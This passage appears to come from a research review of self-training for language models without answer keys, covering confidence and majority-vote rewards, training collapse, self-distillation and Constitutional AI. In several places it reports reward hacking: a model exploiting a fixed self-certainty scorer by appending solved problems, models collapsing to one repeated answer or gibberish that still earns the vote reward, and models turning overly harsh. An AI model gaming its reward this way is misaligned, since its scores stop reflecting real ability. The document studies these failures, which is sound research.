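Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A second reward is based on entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many tokens:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

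A third, the trajectory reward, is the log-probability of the whole answer divided by its length. Majority voting ignores the probabilities and looks only at the final answers, $a(y_i)$:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y_i)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }a(y_i)=\hat a\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat a$ is the most common final answer in the group.

A model's policy entropy is the average of $H$ over the tokens it writes. Maximising the token-entropy reward is the same as minimising policy entropy, and *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves under simplifying assumptions that the other two confidence rewards also lower it.

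The advantage formula affects vote rewards and confidence rewards differently. If all the answers in a group agree, every vote reward is 1, every advantage is zero, and the problem has no effect on training. Confidence scores are almost never exactly equal, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. Scores of 20.1, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.2 give the same advantages as scores of 10, 10, 30 and 30. A model that is already confident therefore still gets full-sized updates, even if the remaining differences in confidence have nothing to do with correctness. This could explain why a tuned model would get worse under a confidence reward instead of staying the same.

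### The same training before and after tuning

Zhao and colleagues got good results from pretrained models. Self-certainty training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with the answer key raised it to 63.6%.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three confidence rewards on four models that they describe as base models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math) and one tuned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The training data was the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Each step used 128 problems, with eight answers to each. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B under the self-certainty reward:

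| Model | Test | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | MATH500 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Pretrained | GSM8K | 64.9 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| Instruct | MATH500 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| Instruct | GSM8K | 86.0 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

Unlike the self-ranking experiments, this one compares the model before and after instruction tuning. The pretrained model improved for about 20 steps, or a third of the training set, and then declined, while the Instruct model declined throughout. The Instruct model's MATH500 and GSM8K scores also fell with the other two rewards, and with the trajectory reward its GSM8K score fell 12.8 points in the first 20 steps. The third benchmark, the AIME 2025 competition, was too hard to be informative, since neither version ever solved more than one problem.

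Gains didn't fade on every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, rose from 53.2% to 67.0% on MATH500 after 80 steps of self-certainty training and was still improving. Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 79.8% in 60 steps under the token-entropy reward.

Even at its best, the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B scored lower than the Instruct model did before this training. The pretrained model may therefore have gained from the reward part of what the Instruct model had already gained from instruction tuning.

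### How much of the early gain was better formatting?

For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, formatting accounts for the whole gain. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, and Zhang and colleagues counted right answers with and without the correct format. Before training, 260 were right and correctly formatted, and another 31 were right but wrongly formatted. After 20 steps the numbers were 288 and 1. The score rose by 28 problems, but the total number of right answers slipped from 291 to 289. By step 40 the total was down to 261. (The published table gives 235, but its own entries add up to 261, so the totals for right and wrong answers seem to have changed places.)

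The two Qwen3 models may already have been tuned, and they may have gained in a similar way. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the name Qwen3-1.7B for the instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for the pretrained one. The Qwen3-1.7B in *No Free Lunch* scored 83.6% on GSM8K before Zhang and colleagues trained it, and it reasoned at great length, which also suggests a tuned model. If so, a tuned model gained 16 points on MATH500 in 40 steps of token-entropy training. But Zhang and colleagues cut off answers to that benchmark at 3,072 tokens, and their examples show the original model finding the right answer and then rechecking it until it reached the limit. Shorter answers would therefore raise the score even if the model got no better at mathematics.

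Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where a model reconsiders, and in Qwen2.5-3B's answers their frequency fell from 0.7% to 0.3% over 40 steps of self-certainty training. On this account, the reward at first reduces excessive checking, but with further training the model checks too little. Qwen3-4B doesn't fit this account well, because its use of these words barely changed after step 20, yet its MATH500 score fell from 57.1% to 52.2% over the next 20 steps.

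### Blending the two models

Zhang and colleagues think tuned models fail to gain because their policy entropy is already low. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a pretrained model and its Instruct version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}+(1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained each blend with the self-certainty reward:

| Instruct share $r$ | Starting entropy | Improvement in training |
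|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.812 | Clear |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | Clear |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | Clear |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | Clear |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | Little or none |
| 1 | 0.377 | Little or none |

The results are consistent with the entropy explanation but don't establish it. Blending changes everything that differs between the two models, including how reliably they follow a required format. If a blend with a 20% Instruct share already boxes its answers, it can't improve by learning to box them, which is the easiest way to improve, whatever its entropy. The improvement also disappears when entropy falls from 0.489 to 0.436, even though a much larger fall, from 0.709 to 0.489, left a clear improvement. A better test would change only the entropy, or score the blends on correct answers regardless of format.

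Other experiments also count against entropy as the main cause. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced more varied solutions than Qwen models during training but improved less. That training used the answer key, so the difference wasn't specific to self-generated rewards. In mathematics, the distinguishing factor was how often the written reasoning supported the final answer, which happened much less often with Llama.

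### Rise, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, to compare majority voting and four confidence rewards. At first, majority voting matched or beat training with the answer key, but later accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Varying the sampling temperature, the batch settings, the number of answers and the penalty for drifting from the starting model mostly changed only when the decline began. Even with the most stable settings for majority voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

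The rewards failed in different ways. Performance under majority voting and self-certainty declined gradually. Rewarding the raw probability of an answer made answers very short, since every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

He and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the model's initial confidence matches correctness. They trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with the trajectory reward. The model's default answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training increased the model's confidence in its original default answer, whether right or wrong.

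*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger form of collapse. Its method, Self-Rewarded Training, used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers to each problem. When trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, the model reached the same peak accuracy on other competitions as it did when trained with the answer key. On DAPO, it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached with the answer key. It then began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

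A model can earn the maximum vote reward by giving the same answer to every problem, and this may be easier to learn than mathematics. Sharpening each problem's answers separately would also earn the maximum, but the model would then settle on a different answer for each problem. The peak came before the model had seen every DAPO problem once, so repeated problems can't have caused the decline that followed.

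Training repeatedly on a small set of problems seems to avoid collapse. He et al. trained on 32 or 128 problems for 600 steps without collapse, but training on 512 or more always led to it. Shafayat et al. suggest this is because the model soon gives a unanimous answer to each problem in a small set, after which the reward has no further effect. They also prevented or delayed collapse by training only on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify by how strongly the votes agreed.

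Taking rewards from the original model instead of the one being trained helped in one experiment and hurt in another. Shafayat and colleagues stabilised training by taking all the majority votes from the original model. But when Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score self-certainty, the trained model learned to raise its score by appending an already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed near step 100. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. A fixed scorer is easier to exploit than a fixed label because it accepts any text, while a label requires the model to match a single answer.

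Zhao and colleagues concluded that an updated self-certainty score resists such exploitation, but later experiments don't support this conclusion. Rahman and colleagues saw self-certainty training collapse in every setting they tried.

### Does tuning bring the collapse forward?

He et al. repeated majority-vote training on models at different stages of development. In the Llama family, every version collapsed. The pretrained model collapsed first, at about step 40, followed by a version with extra mathematics pretraining, one with supervised fine-tuning, and finally the Instruct version. In the Qwen family, the pretrained and Instruct versions both reached unanimous votes by step 180. A mathematics-specialised version and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, remained stable.

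He et al. use these results to dispute the entropy explanation, since the pretrained models had higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but did worse and collapsed sooner. But the two papers measure different things. A pretrained model can gain a lot in 20 steps by learning to format its answers and still collapse early, while a tuned model can remain stable without gaining anything.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows the latter problem. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote rewards left its test scores flat or lower. The same rewards improved the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B after it was fine-tuned on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, and they helped more if the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't produce this benefit. So tuning doesn't always reduce the gains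 from majority voting, and some kinds can make them possible.

### The model collapse step

Some models train much longer than others before collapsing, so He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a predictor of how much a model would gain from training with an answer key. Their measure, the model collapse step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of answers for which the vote reward equals the reward from the answer key. It approaches zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

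With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer generally gained more from training with the answer key. The number of steps before collapse predicted this gain better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and measuring it took 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

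The correlation is based on only seven models in two clusters, so much of it may come from whatever separates the three that failed early from the other four. The training needs no correct answers, but calculating reward accuracy as He et al. define it does, even though they present the measure as not needing any.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority-vote training took a model beyond the accuracy of its own votes in results reported by He and colleagues. After training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% on them with single answers, while majority votes over 1,024 answers from the original model had reached only 50.8%. This suggests that training did more than reinforce each problem's most common answer, which could not have raised accuracy above that of the votes.

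Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at the whole batch. Each step adds up the gradients from many problems and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so the effect of errors depends on whether they point the same way across problems. If they do, their total grows in proportion to the number of problems, $B$, but if their directions are unrelated, it grows only like $\sqrt{B}$. The gradients from correct rewards share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

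Wilson and colleagues checked this by scoring the same answers in different ways. When they flipped 20% of the correct rewards at random on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine between the vote update and the correct update was about 1 for all five models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

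Tuning therefore doesn't seem to spoil the direction of the first majority-vote update, but it may do so for confidence rewards. With a correction for length, the self-certainty update had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.97 with the correct update on the Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two tuned Llamas. This would fit the poor results of confidence rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But all the Qwen models in this comparison were pretrained and both Llamas were tuned, so the difference could come from the model family rather than tuning.

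The measurements also leave out the hardest problems, those where all of the model's answers are wrong. Wilson and colleagues excluded them because the correct update is zero, which leaves nothing to compare. Majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer to these problems. A difficult dataset contains more such problems, which might be why Shafayat and colleagues saw an earlier collapse on DAPO than on MATH.

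Updating the model in a good direction at each step also doesn't guarantee a good final model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward. On MATH500, the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with the answer key. Over nine steps of the majority-vote run, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were too short to show whether this accumulation leads to the collapses that others saw after hundreds of steps.

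Wilson et al. expect repeated training on the same problems to cause trouble because errors could add up. The results of He et al. on small datasets are evidence against this. Even when they trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong, accuracy improved on AIME 2024 and another competition. There was no collapse, though better formatting could explain some of the improvement.

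### Beyond mathematics

Majority voting suits mathematics because final answers are easy to compare. Two correct computer programs may look completely different, so Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested only confidence rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one of the models that had remained stable under majority voting in mathematics. With the token-entropy reward, its accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming test peaked at 16.6% after 30 steps and then declined. Training with real test cases reached a slightly lower 15.4% after 100 steps. The self-certainty reward had the worst final result, with accuracy at 9.3% by step 200. Under all four confidence rewards, the average answer shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100, and most of the reasoning disappeared.

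There is very little evidence on open-ended conversation. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 3.7% to 7.1%. Training on the same problems with the answer key raised it to 6.9%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in a chat format, which a tuned model can already do. None of these experiments used confidence rewards on the kind of harmlessness questions where Tulu 2 DPO got worse.

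## When have post-trained models improved on their own output?

In 2026, several research teams improved fully post-trained models in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming without an answer key or an outside teacher. These results are good evidence against a general limit on self-training, but they provide much less evidence about self-alignment.

### Answers that pass the model's own checks

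Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, started from Alibaba's post-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions from a public collection and ignored the answers that came with them. The model wrote eight solutions to each question, and the same model then put every solution through three checks:

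1. It read only the solution, guessed what the question had been, and judged whether the guess matched the real question.
2. It looked for factual errors, wrong calculations and faulty logic.
3. It worked out its own reference solution and accepted the candidate only if it was complete and at least 95% correct.

The model ran each check five times, and a single rejection eliminated the solution. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question, and ran only one round.

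Unanimous voting can make a mediocre judge strict. Suppose one vote passes 95% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones. Requiring five independent passing votes would let through 77% of the right ones and 8% of the wrong ones. But as with averaged grades, extra votes don't help against a mistake the judge makes every time.

These are the scores before and after training, in per cent. The first two tests are mathematics competitions, the next two are mostly expert-level science, and the last two are programming.

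| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 9.7 → 12.7 | 59.3 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 64.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 6.7 → 10.0 | 39.3 → 46.0 | 42.3 → 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 16.7 → 26.4 | 50.8 → 60.4 | 61.1 → 63.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.3 → 11.4 | 8.5 → 10.0 | 8.7 → 12.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 9.0 → 11.3 | 45.1 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 42.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 37.5 → 41.9 | 32.4 → 38.2 |

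Lee and Liang's headline gains for the 4B model are 16.7 points in mathematics, 11.1 in science and 8.3 in programming, but each figure is the sum of the gains on two tests. The average gains per test were 8.4, 5.6 and 4.2 points. For the 0.6B model, the averages were 3.2, 4.4 and 2.1, and for the 8B model they were 4.6, 2.7 and 5.0.

Some of the starting scores look too low. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The 0.6B model rose from below that level to just above it, so it may have learned only to give a valid answer. The 8B model also started below the 4B model in programming, which suggests that something other than ability lowered its score.

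### How much did the filter contribute?

Lee and Liang repeated the experiment on the 4B model with different numbers of samples and votes. These are the average gains over the two tests in each subject, in points:

| Samples per question | Votes per check | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | – | 2.4 | 3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
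| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Lee and Liang conclude that strict filtering works best with many samples, because a strict filter on a single sample leaves too few solutions to train on. The table only loosely supports this. In science, four samples with three votes gave the best result, but the settings on either side gained less than unfiltered training did. Each row is one training run, so some of this variation is probably noise.

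The filter's advantage in mathematics is also smaller on the tests used to choose checkpoints, which contain many more problems. On those tests, training with the strictest filter gained 5.0 points on average and unfiltered training gained 3.8. The two competitions in the table have only 30 problems each, and the filter's advantage is about two problems per competition. Filtering clearly decided the outcome only in programming, where the unfiltered model lost 1.9 points and the filtered one gained 5.8 on the test used to choose checkpoints.

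Replacing the wording of all three checks with a plain request to judge correctness reduced the average mathematics gain from 8.4 points to 4.9. Training on every accepted solution, instead of one per question, also reduced it to 4.9.

The method relies on the generation-verification gap, and Lee and Liang measured something close to it. Without training the 4B model, they used the same checks to choose among eight answers at test time. This raised its mathematics scores by an average of 7.4 points but required up to 168 model calls per problem. Training the model raised scores slightly more, with only one call per problem. If one round of training captured the whole gap, a second may add little, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues.

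### Raw code as training data

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, left out the checks. Their team at Apple had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. This was also a single round. All six models improved. The scores are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt:

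| Starting model | LiveCodeBench v6, before | After | Gain on v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 3.1 |

The v5 column is a useful check, because v5 has 374 problems to v6's 131 and the team searched for good settings on v6.

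The training data differed from the models' ordinary output because of how the team sampled it. At temperature $T$, a model picks token $v$ with probability

$$p_T(v)=\frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u}p(u)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the token probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Truncation then removes unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. For the Qwen models, the team used temperatures of 1.1 to 1.6 and kept at most 20 tokens.

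Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, but many wrong ones each have a little probability. At a "fork", several continuations could work, such as a loop or a recursive function. Raising the temperature makes the model try more approaches at forks but also causes more errors at locks, and lowering it does the reverse. Training on truncated samples makes the model give unlikely tokens less probability, so a higher temperature then causes fewer errors.

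They illustrate this with a toy problem in which success requires one good choice at a fork and three right tokens at locks. Training raises the probability of the right token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%, so the model gets through all three locks 85% of the time instead of 42%. With the best temperature for each model, the overall success rate rises from 8.3% to 13.8%.

Temperature alone shouldn't achieve this. If training without truncation fitted the samples perfectly, the new model's probabilities would be proportional to $p^{1/T_{\text{train}}}$, and sampling from it at $T_{\text{eval}}$ would give

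$$p^{1/(T_{\text{train}}T_{\text{eval}})}$$

Setting the original model's temperature to $T_{\text{train}}T_{\text{eval}}$ gives the same result. In the experiments without truncation, this product explained most of the variation in scores. Runs with truncation reached higher scores.

The method therefore gains from the difference between the model's ordinary sampling distribution and a better-shaped one that the model already nearly contains. Retuning the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct recovered only about one of the 13 points. But the team didn't test a two-step sampler, which would remove unlikely tokens at one temperature and choose among the rest at another. With a perfect fit, such a sampler could reproduce the trained model without training.

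The training samples did not have to be correct programs. In one test, the team sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Many turned into gibberish partway through. Qwen3-30B-Instruct still improved from 42.4% to 48.1% after training on them. The 48.1% is the best result from 100 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, but 62 of them beat the starting score.

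The smaller models also got worse on some tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting. Llama's AIME score fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, largely because it had begun to answer math problems with code.

### Why did unfiltered code help in one case and hurt in the other?

The most obvious difference is the sampling. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, which sharpens the distribution even where several next tokens are plausible and removes fewer of the unlikely ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model learns less from such samples. But their Llama run also used a temperature of 0.8, with tighter truncation, and still improved, so a low temperature can't be enough on its own to cause harm.

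The amount of training differed even more. Lee and Liang trained the 4B model for up to 4,000 steps of 64 examples, or up to 28 passes through a dataset with one solution to each of 9,168 questions. The Apple team trained the closest comparable model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, for 300 steps of 32 examples, or about one pass, with a peak learning rate a quarter as high. It seems to me that the harm more likely came from heavy repetition of unchecked programs, including their mistakes. Nobody has yet varied the sampling and the amount of training separately, so this is a guess.

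A third experiment supports light training but weakens the case for high temperatures. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on its own unfiltered output for five rounds, with one pass through the new data in each. With standard sampling, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 37.9% to 41.5%. With settings modelled on Apple's, including a temperature of 1.5, it fell by 1.9 percentage points.

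A possible reason is that, under the effective-temperature formula, five perfectly fitted rounds at a temperature of 1.5 would flatten the surviving probabilities as much as one round at $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. Long and colleagues also tested every model with the same sampling settings, while the Apple team adjusted them after training. A successful recipe may therefore need changes before it is repeated.

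Standard sampling had its own cost. Over the five rounds, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts slipped from 72.0% to 70.4%, and the average number of structurally different correct programs per problem fell from 12.8 to 8.5. (A filter that executes the code is a different matter, since it brings in outside information. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) reports gains that build up over rounds with one.)

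### A teacher that has seen an answer

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, also removed the question set, giving Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models only topic names, such as "college mathematics". The model wrote a question with a worked solution and a final answer. It then had to reach the same answer twice more without seeing the solution, once from the original question and once from a paraphrase. The method also discarded questions on which the model gave that answer in every attempt, since the model had little left to learn from them.

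Training uses Shenfeld and colleagues' token-by-token correction, with the model's own solution in place of an expert's. The student, which sees only the question, writes an answer. Training then moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the teacher, a copy that has also read the generated solution:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\;\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

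Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the generated solution and $y$ the student's answer, which has $n$ tokens. $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The teacher's parameters $\phi$ are a running average of the student's and move 5% of the way towards them after each update.

The gap here is between what the model does with and without a worked solution in view. It resembles the few-shot gap, except that the material concerns the question itself. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the smaller Gemma model's score when answering without reasoning first rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. When the hint was a solution to a different question, the score reached only 40.2%, so most of the gain depended on relevant content.

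This method ran for several rounds, each with up to 285 new questions. MMLU accuracy was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both 12 and 20. Repeat runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.8 points, so the decline after round seven is small and may not be real, but the improvement had clearly stopped. Sick and colleagues used seven rounds in their main results, which slightly inflates the MMLU score because they compared the different numbers of rounds on MMLU itself.

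### When the generated answer is wrong

Sick and colleagues turned off their filters and replaced up to 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones. The trained model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 42.7% to 40.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same material, accuracy fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, well below the starting score.

In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) explained why a wrong hint does so little damage. They gave the teacher solutions from a larger model and compared the directions in which these pushed the student's probabilities. On problems with images, the directions for a right and a wrong solution to the same problem had a cosine of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for two right solutions. The disagreement was concentrated near the end of the student's response, and the final answer made up only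 about 2% of the tokens. A teacher that sees the solution mostly passes on the reasoning that right and wrong solutions share, whereas fine-tuning on a wrong solution makes the student copy its mistakes.

In that experiment, hints taken from the model's own correct solutions produced a gain of only about one point, compared with two to four points for hints from the larger model. The larger model's stronger reasoning seems to have mattered more than whether the hint's answer was right.

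Sick and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors still enter training, because their checks measure whether the model agrees with itself. The test with replaced answers doesn't address this, because a teacher that can ignore an implausible inserted error may still accept the model's own mistakes, which are plausible to it. The filter discards questions the student always gets right and mistakes it makes every time. Mistakes it makes most of the time can get through, and training may then make them more consistent.

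Majority voting has the same weakness. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, showed the teacher a solution that matched the majority of the model's eight answers, and corrected the answers that disagreed. In a sample of 64 problems, about 13% of the majority answers were wrong. On those problems, training pushes the model away from any correct minority answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the same risk, and adds that the model has little to learn once nearly all its answers agree.

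### Smaller gains when the model reasons first

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out a long chain of thought first, which allows a comparison between a weaker and a stronger version of the same model. Li and colleagues' method raised the 4B model's average over five mathematics tests from 41.0% to 49.5% when it answered directly, but only from 74.9% to 77.1% when it used a chain of thought. The model made fewer errors with a chain of thought, but the method also removed a smaller share of them, 9% compared with 14% for direct answers. For the 8B model, the figures were 8% and 19%.

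The comparison is imperfect because even the thinking-mode runs trained the student on answers written without thinking. Li and colleagues also reported the best of six checkpoints, chosen by test results. Still, the method improved two more heavily tuned Qwen3 Instruct models by similarly small amounts, 1.7 and 1.8 points.

The large gains without thinking may partly come from models learning to answer directly what they could already work out at length. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't raise a model's best performance. Before training, the smaller Gemma model scored 69.9% on MMLU with thinking on, far above the 47.7% it reached without thinking after training. Training raised its score with thinking on by only 1.2 points.

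Mathematics was an exception. On GSM8K, the larger Gemma model's score rose from 84.4% to 93.0% with thinking on, cutting its errors by more than half. A high starting score therefore doesn't always mean a small gain.

Results also depend on how a method uses the model's agreement with itself. With the same problems and number of samples, Li and colleagues tried majority voting and two confidence scores as rewards on the 4B model with thinking turned off. None gained more than 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 when the majority solution served as a hint. These rewards therefore do poorly on tuned models partly because of their own limits, and not only because of how much the models had left to learn.

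### How far this carries over to alignment

All the main tests in these experiments have right answers, and none measured harmlessness, where Tulu 2 DPO lost the most. *Self-Verified Distillation* checks for errors of fact and logic. A model could apply similar checks to refusals or advice, but its verdicts would then depend on the values the training is supposed to improve.

Sick and colleagues came closest to testing honesty. They trained Gemma on its own questions about unlabelled pictures, then tested whether it reported objects that weren't there. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, but mainly because it recognised more of the objects that were present. Models got worse at mathematics and shell scripting after Apple's programming-only training, so self-training can damage abilities outside its subject. It could also make models less harmless, and these experiments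 would not have detected that.

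## What changes when new information enters the loop?

In most of the loops described so far, nearly all the training data came from the model. The data processing inequality limits a closed loop like this, but not one that keeps taking in outside information, such as written principles, new prompts, the results of running code, or fresh human preferences.

Each of these repairs a different part of the training signal. In self-ranking, the signal depends on how much the answers differ in quality and how accurately the judge ranks them. New principles change what counts as quality, so answers that were equally good by the old standard can differ by the new one. New prompts supply problems on which the model still gives both good and bad answers. Running a program gives more accurate labels than reading it. Fresh human preferences can correct a judge's consistent errors. (The example pool in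 *Step-On-Feet Tuning* and the replayed preference data in DICE were outside information too, but from a fixed stock.)

### New principles: Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started from a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful, with no training on harmlessness. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and it often complied. The model then criticised its answer using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and rewrote the answer. It did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts. In one example, it first recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then replaced this with a warning about privacy and the law.

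Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the RLHF model, on these revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on the RLHF model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary prompts. Crowdworkers found the result more harmless but less helpful than the RLHF model that had written its training data. A model trained with RLHF on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness beat it on both.

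A second stage closed the gap in harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model picked the less harmful one according to a randomly chosen principle. The judge was usually a separate pretrained model, so the fine-tuned model was not strictly judging its own answers. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the final models more harmless than the RLHF models, with little loss of helpfulness.

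The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, but the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. The RLHF model trained on those labels was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it was trained to meet.

Changing the target also made the tuned model's own output useful. RLHF for helpfulness had made the model more willing to assist with dangerous requests, but it could still recognise harm when prompted with a principle to check for it. Its default answers were therefore very different from the answers it could give on request. Sixteen short principles can't teach a model much about harm, but they can select behaviour it has already learned. So a model with little left to gain on one target can still improve a great deal on another.

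This may be why principles did not help Tulu 2 DPO. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* also put 16 principles in the prompt, but Tulu already chose the more harmless answer on about 51 of 58 questions, so the principles probably required little that it wasn't already doing. Constitutional AI doesn't show that Tulu would have improved under a new target, because the model it trained on the revisions had only been pretrained.

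Gains also shrank under the new target. Harmlessness scores from a preference model rose with each revision, but inspection showed that the first revision had already removed most of the harm, and helpfulness scores fell. Too much reinforcement learning made the models overly harsh or made them add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### New problems

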